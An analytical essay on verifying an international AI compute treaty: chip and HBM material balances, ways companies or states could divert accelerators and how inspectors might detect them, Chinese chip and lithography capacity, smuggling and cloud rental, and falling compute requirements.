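Someone who hides 32,000 logic dies also needs 192,000 HBM stacks to build accelerators with them, or 0.32% of the 60 million stacks in the year's declared accelerators. If the memory makers are honest and inspectors can trace stacks by serial number, the inspectors will find 192,000 stacks that a maker shipped but no packager reported using. Other companies' records would then expose the fab's false scrap report.

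The check is much weaker if inspectors have only an estimate of HBM output. A 1% standard error on 60 million stacks is 600,000 stacks, three times the number they are looking for. Combining the logic and memory estimates would help a little. If each had an independent error of 1%, their average would have an error of about 0.7%, and the detection threshold would fall from 330,000 accelerators to 233,000.

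A cheater has several ways to get around even an exact count. A packager could claim to have put eight stacks in a product that contains six, and doing this for 96,000 packages would free all the stacks it needs. An electrical test of a few finished packages would reveal the false claim.

A memory maker could hide good stacks in its scrap. If 89% of its stacks work, it would reject about 7.6 million to make the 61.2 million that the industry needs, and 192,000 good stacks would make up only 2.5% of those rejects. Inspectors would have to re-test about 120 rejects for a 95% chance of finding a good one. If they re-tested none, the fab and the memory maker could both blame poor yields, and their records would match.

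The packager has the easiest way to hide chips. If it reports 32,000 good packages as failures, it removes both the dies and the memory stacks from its records, so the component balances still agree. Its declared yield falls by only 0.3 percentage points. However, packaging produces so little scrap that the good packages would be easy to find. If the packager declared 200,000 failures a year, 16% of them would be good, and re-testing 19 would be enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one good package.

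If the fab and the memory maker each had a 50% chance of being caught, and the chances were independent, a scheme that needed both would succeed only a quarter of the time. The chances would be less independent if the scheme involved Samsung, which can make both parts, or a government that ordered its fabs and memory makers to cooperate. Inspectors would then have to rely on physical evidence at each site, or on one of the extra people involved talking.

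### Work in progress and slow leaks

Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator is sold about ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. In the imaginary industry, 1.9 million dies would be between the fab and sale at any moment, and unfinished wafers in the fab would hold about 2.5 million more. If inspectors compared a year's dies with the same year's sales and misjudged the delay by one week, their count would be off by 192,000 chips.

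Epoch AI handles the delay by assigning about 77% of the wafers behind a quarter's sales to the previous quarter and the rest to the same quarter. That estimate is reasonable for market research but far too rough for finding 32,000 missing chips. Inspectors would have to count the unfinished goods at every site on the closing date. The counts should all take place on the same day, because the IAEA lists borrowing material from another plant during an inspection as a known way to conceal a theft. Serial numbers would also expose a borrowed stack if it appeared in two inventories.

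Companies can have good reasons to hold large buffer stocks. Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, of which $3.8 billion was raw materials. Epoch AI assumes that GPUs account for 70–80% of the inventory and that about half of the GPU raw materials are HBM. At $15 per GB and 36 GB per stack, this HBM would amount to about 2.6 million stacks, nearly 14 times what the 32,000 hidden accelerators need. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had around 700,000 finished H200s in stock at the end of 2025. An inspector who accepted a company's figure for stocks this large without counting them could miss many significant quantities.

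An annual balance would also come too late. Someone who stole bare dies could turn them into accelerators in ten weeks and finish a 90-day run 13 weeks later. Even with some time to install the chips, the run could end before the year's books closed. Monthly balances would help, as they do at an enrichment plant. One month's output is 833,000 accelerators, and 1% of that is about 8,300. If 32,000 disappeared in one month, inspectors would have a 93% chance of noticing, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

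A patient cheat would take the same 32,000 dies over a year, or only one from every six wafers. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion. Inspectors could add up the shortfalls over several years, as they do with uranium. If their errors were independent from year to year, detecting a theft of 32,000 dies a year with 95% probability would take about four years at a standard error of 0.2%, but more than a century at 1%. If the error were the same every year, as it would be if they always underestimated yield by the same amount, adding up the shortfalls would never reveal the theft.

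### The chips that already exist

A mistake in the opening stock carries over into every later balance. Governments could ask owners to declare what they have, but Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary declarations would satisfy anyone. Some owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Tracing past sales helps, but it doesn't identify every owner. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a specific company, and attributed 1.12 million of them to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners elsewhere.

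Sales estimates can also misstate computing power even when the number of chips is nearly right. Epoch AI's model undercounts Blackwells but overcounts H100s and H200s by about 300,000, which partly offsets the shortfall and puts the total within about 2% of Nvidia's own figure. But Blackwells are faster, so the model still misses the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s.

Factory archives would be a better starting point. Foundries' old wafer maps show how many good dies they made, and the final test logs should list the finished accelerators, often with the numbers stored in their fuses. The people who wrote these records didn't have a treaty in mind, so they had little reason to falsify them. Inspectors would still have to check for gaps and for orders placed by front companies.

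The archives would also let inspectors estimate how many old chips are missing without checking every chip. They could draw serial numbers at random from the test logs and ask the last known owners to produce those chips. If 935 chips drawn from a stock of 10 million all turned up, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 32,000 were missing. If 30 out of 1,000 didn't turn up, the best estimate would be 300,000 missing, give or take about 100,000. This partly answers the objection to voluntary declarations, because the choice of chips wouldn't depend on what owners had declared. But owners have been throwing away broken chips for years without certificates, so some of the missing chips would no longer exist.

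Old chips are worth finding even when newer ones outnumber them. According to Epoch AI, the A100's generation fell from 82% of Nvidia's total computing power in spring 2023 to 21% at the end of 2024. But the generation's own computing power fell by only about 7%, to 8.2 × 10^20 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, those chips together could do 10^26 operations in three and a half days.

### Broken, retired and resold chips

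Published failure rates for accelerators measure such different things that inspectors can't use them to write off part of the stock. SpaceDaily reported that a Meta study of its Llama model found an annual failure rate of 9%. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM found that 2–5% of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month, and much of it needed repair by the vendor. Because repaired machines go back to work, adding up the monthly failures would overstate how many chips IBM lost in a year.

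*DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports much lower figures. It followed 128 second-hand V100s, Nvidia's main AI chip from 2017, for a year. The cluster had 58 incidents, and restarts and similar fixes resolved 50 of them. The other eight required replacing five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. That is a GPU failure rate of 0.8%, although with so few chips the true rate could easily be 4%.

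The best long-term data come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes the first failures of Titan's 19,319 GPUs. In 1,127 cases the computer lost its connection to the GPU, and in 3,093 the GPU had a memory error too severe to correct. Together these affected about 22% of the GPUs. Failures were more common at the top of each cabinet, where the cooling air arrived warmer, so even identical chips in the same building can fail at different rates.

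*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) covers newer chips, including A100s and H100s, over two and a half years. It finds that their memory is more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU, measured by the average time between errors. It also projects that large systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to handle failures. But an error may only interrupt a job, so an inspector can't use the study to work out how many chips have permanently failed.

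Uncertainty about the failure rate greatly affects the balance. From a stock of 10 million chips, an annual failure rate of 1% would remove 100,000 in the first year, and a rate of 9% would remove 900,000. After five years the difference would be almost 3.3 million. If inspectors accepted 9% as normal, an owner whose chips failed at 1% could take most of the difference and report those chips as broken. The draft treaty's rule of counting broken chips until officials certify their destruction would prevent this, and it should also cover chips that a manufacturer replaces under warranty.

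Most old chips probably leave service because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the popular claim of a three-year maximum lifespan to an anonymous Google employee in what looks like a paid interview. Goedecke counters with Google's statement that it still runs eight-year-old TPUs at full load, and a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired an A100 server. More than 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled part of Titan's cabinets survived three years. This evidence doesn't prove that today's hotter chips will last as long, but an inspectorate would be reckless to assume that they won't.

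Company accounts are no substitute for a destruction record either. AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X accelerators in 2025 after export rules blocked their sale. Later that year it reversed $360 million of the write-down because it had obtained licenses and sold some of the chips. *DumpsterCluster* ran language models on V100s that their first owners had already given up. Old chips like these still have some resale value, so owners may be slow to hand them over for crushing. An inspectorate could offer to buy them for slightly more than the second-hand price.

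## Production outside the monitored supply chain

A production count would most likely have gaps in China, which has its own chip designers, foundries and memory makers. Nobody outside the country knows exactly what they make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, will produce AI chips equal to 880,000 H100s in 2026. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, but enough for 27 clusters of 32,000 H100s, each able to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days.

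### How many chips Huawei makes

Published figures for Huawei's Ascend accelerators in 2025 differ by a factor of four. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, according to The Decoder, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. The officials may have left out chips built from the dies that Huawei obtained through Sophgo.

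For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million accelerators, while Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that Huawei plans to make as many as 1.6 million dies. Huawei's main accelerators contain two dies each, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for only 800,000 accelerators. Huawei's plan also includes dies already in stock and relies on the company's own yield forecasts.

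It is hard to tell from these totals how much SMIC, Huawei's Chinese foundry, can make, because TSMC could have supplied nearly all the dies. The Decoder puts Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies at 2.9 million. On Epoch AI's figures, Huawei made about 300,000 single-die 910Bs and 610,000 two-die 910Cs from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and will make another 430,000 910Cs in 2026. If one package in five fails, as Epoch assumes, those chips need about 3 million dies.

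The newer Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. Each 950 has two dies of about 400 mm², and a wafer holds 143 such dies. As an example, Epoch AI supposes that SMIC gets a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone processor. In the Poisson yield model, the same defect rate would leave 35% of the 950's dies without defects, or 50 per wafer.

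Epoch's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million of Huawei's 950 chips. At 50 good dies per wafer, they would take about 4,500 wafers a month, or 7% of SMIC's capacity. Even at a yield of 10%, they would take about a quarter. SMIC also makes phone chips and serves other AI chip designers, such as Cambricon, which aims to make half a million AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Still, SMIC could probably make many more logic dies than Huawei packages into chips, and outsiders would have no way of knowing how many were in storage.

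Huawei is also expanding its own factories, and The Decoder reports that their capacity could match or exceed SMIC's by 2026. Counts of finished chips lag behind what these fabs are starting to produce. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar processes. At that pace, an Ascend finished in December was started around April.

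### Memory from stockpiles, smugglers and Chinese factories

In September 2025 SemiAnalysis concluded that HBM had replaced logic dies as the main limit on Ascend production. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks of 16 GB each before American controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million, and calculates how many were left at the start of 2026. A 910B uses four of these stacks and a 910C uses eight, so the chips Huawei had made by then contained about 6.1 million. Allowing for failed packages, Huawei would have used up 7.6 million:

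10.4 million − 7.6 million = 2.8 million stacks

The remaining HBM stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after further packaging losses. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed packaging yield of 80%. At 90%, the stacks would be enough for 410,000 chips, and at 70% for only 150,000. An inspector with Huawei's packaging records could calculate the actual yield.

Smuggled memory is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI infers the amount from unusually high revenue at two distributors, assuming a price of $15 per GB, and calls the result highly speculative. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times more than usual. If the buyers paid $45 per GB, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory. Stacks recovered from other products would add to the supply.

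CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was producing small quantities of HBM3E by August 2026, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. Popa, summarizing a Reuters report from late October, writes that only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In testing, the speed of CXMT's HBM3E was closer to that of SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months.

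In the SemiAnalysis forecasts that Epoch AI uses, CXMT goes from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Its output of working stacks could grow even faster, because raising the yield from 25% to 70% would give 2.8 times as many stacks from the same number of wafers.

Huawei also sells accelerators with memory under its own brand names. Tom's Hardware named CXMT as Huawei's development partner, but Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that Huawei's HBM has no named source and that no Chinese maker produces HBM in volume yet. Some of Huawei's memory may not be HBM. A purported photograph of the 950PR, a version of the Ascend 950, shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM, and Epoch AI thinks it is more like LPDDR.

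The table gives Epoch's breakdown of Huawei's production in 2026.

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | LPDDR or similar, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM stockpiled by 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The figure of 240,000 looks too high if Downing is right that Chinese HBM was not yet in volume production in late November.

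HBM is still the main constraint in late 2026. Popa reports that Chinese designers cannot get enough advanced memory to raise output, and that Huawei and three others raised prices by 20–50% in September as memory costs rose. But Huawei has partly worked around the shortage, since half of the accelerators in the table use no HBM. The 950PR, which uses none, has the same logic dies as the 950DT but less than half its memory bandwidth. An inspectorate that relied on counting HBM stacks would miss every 950PR.

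The HBM shortage should also ease. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese factories in 2026, but expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents that year with Chinese HBM alone. In an optimistic scenario, the figure reaches 12–18 million in 2030.

### Chinese lithography machines

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had secretly built a prototype EUV machine in a Shenzhen laboratory. According to StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*, which draws on the Reuters report, former ASML engineers reverse-engineered the machine and finished it in early 2025. It could produce EUV light but had not made any working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.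 According to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, the mirrors were one of the biggest obstacles, and the team got parts by salvaging older machines and buying through middlemen.

The prototype had still made no chips by August 2026, according to James (2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). In October, Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography (WinFuture, 2026, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*). The same month, a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, presented a 15-watt EUV light source that was three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). Experts doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

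Those experts are judging whether the machine could compete commercially, a much higher standard than a secret plant would have to meet. Commercial EUV sources produce around 500 watts. If everything else worked as well as in ASML's machine rated at 220 wafers an hour, a 15-watt source could expose six or seven wafers an hour. Running half the time, with 20 passes per wafer, it would make about 120 finished wafers a month. No foundry could make money at that rate, but a state that wanted only a few thousand accelerators might accept it. For now, the mirrors are still a good reason to think it can't be done.

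China is much further along with immersion DUV, which can make 7-nanometer chips through multiple patterning. It has begun mass-producing its own immersion machines, with deliveries to major chipmakers planned for 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s, as ChinaTechNews.com points out in *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

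The forecast could still be right, because James puts Chinese production at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. But even five unregistered machines a year would leave a serious gap in an inspectorate's register. An immersion machine that makes 164,000 passes a month can pattern about 1,500 wafers a month if each wafer needs 110 exposures.

A complete register could also have resolved a dispute in June 2026. The US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026, *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*). ASML denied ever having shipped one there (Shilov, 2026, *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*), and others ridiculed the claim (Liu, 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*). The denial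 covers only ASML's own shipments, and a customer could in theory have resold a machine. Inspectors with a list of serial numbers could have visited the 300 or so machines and checked whether one was missing.

### A known fab that refuses inspection

If a country kept inspectors out of a known fab, outsiders could still estimate its size from satellite images, which show the building's construction, power supply and cooling equipment. Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips* reports that the Financial Times used such images to show that Huawei had rapidly built several large facilities in Shenzhen. However, a fab making AI chips looks the same from above as one making phone chips.

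Tool purchases are better evidence of what a fab can do. Investigators would need sales records from the toolmakers, because one country's customs data can miss many sales. SemiAnalysis gives the example of an etching chamber that the American company Lam Research is barred from exporting to China from its US factories. Lam could legally sell the same chamber to an advanced Chinese fab from its Malaysian factory, as long as no Americans took part. Company accounts can also provide hints. According to Epoch AI, China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of machines for stacking dies, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. That suggests Chinese companies are preparing to stack chips, but it doesn't show which plants will do it. Foreign toolmakers' sales records will become less useful as Chinese fabs buy more Chinese tools.

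Job advertisements often name the location and the kind of process. If a fab that claimed to make simple chips hired many specialists in multiple patterning, inspectors would have reason to doubt its claim. People with inside knowledge can reveal more, as Reuters' unnamed sources did about the EUV prototype.

Taking apart a finished chip gives the firmest evidence of who made it. One such teardown found TSMC logic dies and Samsung or SK Hynix memory in the Ascend 910C. A teardown says nothing about how many chips exist, but serial numbers might. Allied statisticians in the Second World War used the numbers on captured German tanks to estimate how many Germany was building. If the manufacturer numbers its chips in order from 1, and m is the highest number found on k randomly collected chips, the estimated total is

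N ≈ m(1 + 1/k) − 1

If the highest serial number among 20 chips is 760,000, the estimate is about 798,000 chips, with a standard error of roughly 5%. A manufacturer that knew about the method could defeat it by assigning the numbers at random.

If none of this settled the question, the inspectorate could assume maximum production. If SMIC devoted all 60,000 wafers a month to the Ascend 950, with the yields assumed above, it could make 14 million accelerators a year, equal to about 7 million H100s, or eight times Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output. An agreement with national limits could count all 7 million against China until it let inspectors in. That would give China a strong reason to open its fabs, provided it wanted to stay in the agreement.

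### The smallest useful plant

A covert plant would need to be big enough to matter but small enough to escape notice. To make 32,000 H100-equivalents in a year with chips like the Ascend 950, which is about half as fast as an H100, it would need to produce 64,000 working accelerators. If a fifth of the packages failed, it would have to assemble 80,000, using 160,000 good dies at two per package.

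| Share of dies that work | Good dies per wafer | Wafer starts needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 50 | 270 |
| 10% | 14 | 930 |
| 3% | 4 | 3,100 |

These numbers are tiny for a fab. At the 10% yield, the plant would need about 102,000 exposures a month, which one immersion lithography machine could handle. The plant would still need at least one of every other kind of tool, and spares for those that break often, so it can't shrink in proportion to its output.

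The need for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would not necessarily prevent this production either. At eight HBM stacks each, 80,000 packages need 640,000 stacks, about 5% of what Chinese companies stockpiled in 2024. The designer could also replace HBM with LPDDR, as Huawei apparently did for the 950PR.

### An undeclared line inside a declared fab

Such a small line would be easiest to put inside a working fab, which already has the water, gases, power and staff. If a fab that started 60,000 wafers a month added a secret line for 930 more, its consumption would rise by about 1.6%, too little to stand out from normal variation.

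*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests borrowing design information verification, in which inspectors check a plant's layout for secret rooms. Baker and colleagues explain that nuclear inspectors do this partly during construction, while they can still see where the pipes go. Most fabs that matter already exist, so chip inspectors would have to compare floor plans with the building's outside dimensions and trace gas lines and overhead rails to where they end. A hidden production line needs a lot of large equipment, so a thorough search of one building should find it.

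A more careful cheater would split the work between two sites. The declared fab could print only the most precise layers, and an older plant could do the rest. This would risk contaminating the wafers and misaligning their layers, but inspectors would have no complete secret production line to find. They would have to detect the scheme by checking the declared fab's lithography records and looking for wafers that left the fab unfinished.

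### What a secret fab needs

A completely secret fab would have to supply everything itself. The table is based on the plant that starts 930 wafers a month, with illustrative assumptions of 3,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 8,000 liters of water per wafer, and 2 milliliters of photoresist (the light-sensitive coating) per exposure.

| Need | Rough amount | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
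| Chipmaking tools | At least one of each kind | Sales, service visits and orders for spare parts |
| Electricity | 4 megawatts | Very little, since many factories use as much |
| Ultrapure water | 250,000 liters a day | A water treatment plant and chemical waste |
| Process gases | Regular deliveries | Orders for toxic gases that few companies sell |
| Photoresist | 200 liters a month | Repeat orders from a few specialized suppliers |
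| Masks | One full set per design | Orders at a mask maker, or a mask shop on site |
| Engineers | Hundreds | Recruitment, people leaving other fabs, leaks |
| Yield learning | Several years | Continued purchases with no products on sale |

A chip plant's bulkiest supplies, electricity and clean water, are the least useful for identifying it. A plant drawing 4 megawatts uses well under the 10 megawatts at which satellites can reliably spot a data center, and display and battery factories also need clean water. Photoresist is easier to track because few companies make it, even though a month's supply fits in one drum. It also spoils within months, so the plant can't stockpile ten years' worth. Photoresist makers could report all their customers to the inspectorate, but Chinese suppliers would have to report too, which again requires China's cooperation.

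A secret fab would be hardest to find if its owner disguised it as an ordinary one. China has many plants that make simple chips for cars and appliances, which legitimately buy gases, photoresist and DUV machines. An agreement that let inspectors visit only leading-edge fabs would leave all of these plants as possible hiding places.

### Whether a state could build one

Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret fabs for frontier AI chips infeasible now, and probably for some years, because such fabs are too complex and large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls secretly building a chip supply chain "very difficult" and suggests that international rules with whistleblower programs may be enough to detect it. Neither source supports this judgment with an estimate of cost, construction time or probability of detection.

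TSMC's first fab in Arizona gives a rough idea of cost and time. TSMC announced it in 2020 as a $12 billion plant for 20,000 wafers a month, began construction in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. If cost scaled with output, a plant for 930 wafers a month would cost about $560 million. The real cost would be higher, probably more than a billion dollars, because even a small plant needs certain tools. A large state could easily afford that. A secret plant would probably take longer than TSMC's to reach volume production, because secrecy would slow construction and TSMC used a process that already worked in Taiwan.

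The odds of a leak depend mostly on how many people know about the project and how likely each is to talk. Suppose 1,000 people work on it for five years. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it in any given year, the probability that someone exposes it is more than 99%. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the probability is 39%. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and it would differ between countries. Managers of the Chinese EUV project kept its thousands of engineers in isolated teams. The public did not learn of the prototype until months after it was finished, though this was still before the project had produced a working chip. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier.

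Most countries could not feasibly build a secret fab for advanced chips, but the countries whose compliance matters most have the best chance of doing so. Most countries have no engineers who have run a 7-nanometer process, and they would have to buy nearly every tool abroad. In China, SMIC already makes 7-nanometer chips with DUV machines. SMIC could send experienced staff and a proven set of process steps to a second site, which would save years of work on raising yields. South Korea, Taiwan and the United States could do the same with better tools.

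Koopmanschap and Barten argue that secret data centers will become a problem before secret fabs do, because a fab is larger and easier to detect than a data center big enough to break the same limit. This seems right for a strict limit. A cluster of 320 H100s draws about 0.3 megawatts and could be hidden almost anywhere, but a fab needs its full set of tools to make even 320 chips. If it takes 32,000 H100s to break the limit, the fab might be harder to detect, since the cluster would draw about 32 megawatts and the fab only 4.

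Better algorithms would also help a builder who is willing to wait. If the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls by two-thirds each year, work that takes 32,000 H100s today would take about 400 after four years, roughly the time it took TSMC to build the Arizona fab. At a 10% yield, the new plant would need about 140 wafers to make enough dies.

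## What a production count says about location, use and capability

Inspectors with a perfect production count, based on records from every fab and packaging line and a known opening stock, could work out how many accelerators exist and how fast each runs. They still wouldn't know where the chips were or who was using them. The danger from a given number of chips would also keep changing as AI methods improved.

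### Chips that disappear after sale

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's.

Epoch combined two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and press reports describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total to account for allegations that may be wrong and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The scaling is largely guesswork. Epoch assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud are, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number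 of chips each one probably handles. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024 (CNAS 2025). Epoch later estimated 169,000 for the same year, but it took some of its assumptions about sellers from the CNAS study, so the agreement between them is weak evidence that either estimate is accurate.

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers from an American manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of these servers in 2024 and 2025, and the defendants had many of them sent on to China in unmarked boxes. At least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. Epoch AI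 estimates that the whole case involves about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s.

Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of dummy servers to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, a contractor and a broker allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto the dummies. The contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a co-founder of Super Micro denies the charges. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

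A production count would have been correct throughout this scheme. The factories had made the chips, and the sales records would have listed the Southeast Asian company as their buyer. Inspectors who tested the chips' electronic identities would have detected the dummies despite their stickers, because a dummy has no working chip to respond to the test. But the test would have shown only that the real chips were somewhere else.

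### Chips that stay put and work for someone else

A Chinese company can also rent restricted chips over the internet instead of importing them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. American rules generally allowed such rentals at the time. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what their customers run, although they have the technical means to do so.

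King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is everything available to rent after subtracting chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, and chips used by the leading American AI developers. The lower figure is based on reported deals, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it. A production count couldn't narrow this range, because all 9 million could be in declared data centers with legitimate owners.

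Grunewald (2026) concludes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Other estimates roughly support this. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of the computing power physically in China, the total there is about 2 million. Adding 670,000 rented H100-equivalents gives 2.65 million, half of it smuggled or rented. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports similar totals: 2.7 million from counting chips, and 2.8 million from adding up the work that Chinese AI companies seem to be doing. The second method relies heavily on guesses, so the close match may be luck.

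On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around its chip restrictions through data centers in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Data centers and chip exporters will have to investigate who owns or controls their customers, and sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil will need a license. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get one.

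If companies comply, the rule should produce records of users, which no factory has. Tan points out that determined renters could still hide by splitting their work between several data centers or signing up through shell companies. A sale to a company operating inside the United States isn't an export, so export rules have little effect on chips there. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two of Nvidia's California customers have Chinese owners.

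### Training, serving users or standing idle

The total stock sets an upper limit on the size of a training run. The table gives this limit for 90-day runs, assuming the same H100 speed as the earlier calculation of a significant quantity.

| Stock | H100-equivalents | Largest 90-day run | Simultaneous runs of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country with few chips | 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 | 0 |
| Chips smuggled into China by 2025 | 660,000 | 2 × 10^27 | 20 |
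| World stock at the end of 2025 | 20 million | 6 × 10^28 | 620 |

The limit is useful for the country with few chips, which could not have finished a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, whatever its government claimed or concealed, provided that it had no smuggled chips and rented none abroad. The limit does not help for the world as a whole, because a run of that size would occupy about 0.16% of the chips. The count would be the same whether there had been no such runs, one or fifty.

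Sales records don't show which chips are training models either. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI, so the buyer of a chip is often not the company that trains models on it. Epoch AI estimates that the top AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest serves other companies, runs other kinds of AI or isn't switched on yet. An operator can also move chips from one job to another by changing the software. A company using 320,000 H100s to answer users' questions could move a tenth of them to a forbidden training run, and its customers might notice only slower replies.

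Factory records don't show how chips are used, so inspectors need data from the operators or the chips themselves. Some developers have begun to share a little of this data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their computing power, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. The company also plans to let independent evaluators work inside it with access to its internal data. These steps are voluntary and cover only one developer.

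### Getting more from the same chips

A fixed limit on chips restricts AI capability less as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many AI tests on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Using this scale, it estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of about six each year, which is faster than most earlier estimates.

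If the rate stays at sixfold, the number of chips needed for the same result after T years is

N(T) = N₀ / 6^T

After three years it has fallen by a factor of 6³, or 216. The table starts from the 32,000 H100s needed today for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations and includes the slower, threefold trend that Scher and colleagues cite. The last column shows how much a fixed limit of 32,000 chips would loosen.

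| Years | H100s needed, threefold a year | H100s needed, sixfold a year | What 32,000 H100s could match, in today's H100s (sixfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 10,700 | 5,300 | 192,000 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 890 | 1.2 million |
| 3 | 1,200 | 150 | 6.9 million |

By the third year, a developer could do the work with about 17 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Negotiators who fixed the limit at 32,000 would in effect have agreed to a limit of 6.9 million.

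Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world. A treaty that banned only training runs above that size would have allowed them. Kaplan adds that outsiders have usually overestimated the computing power behind these models, so inspectors who tried to infer the size of a model's training run from its abilities would probably have suspected violations that never happened.

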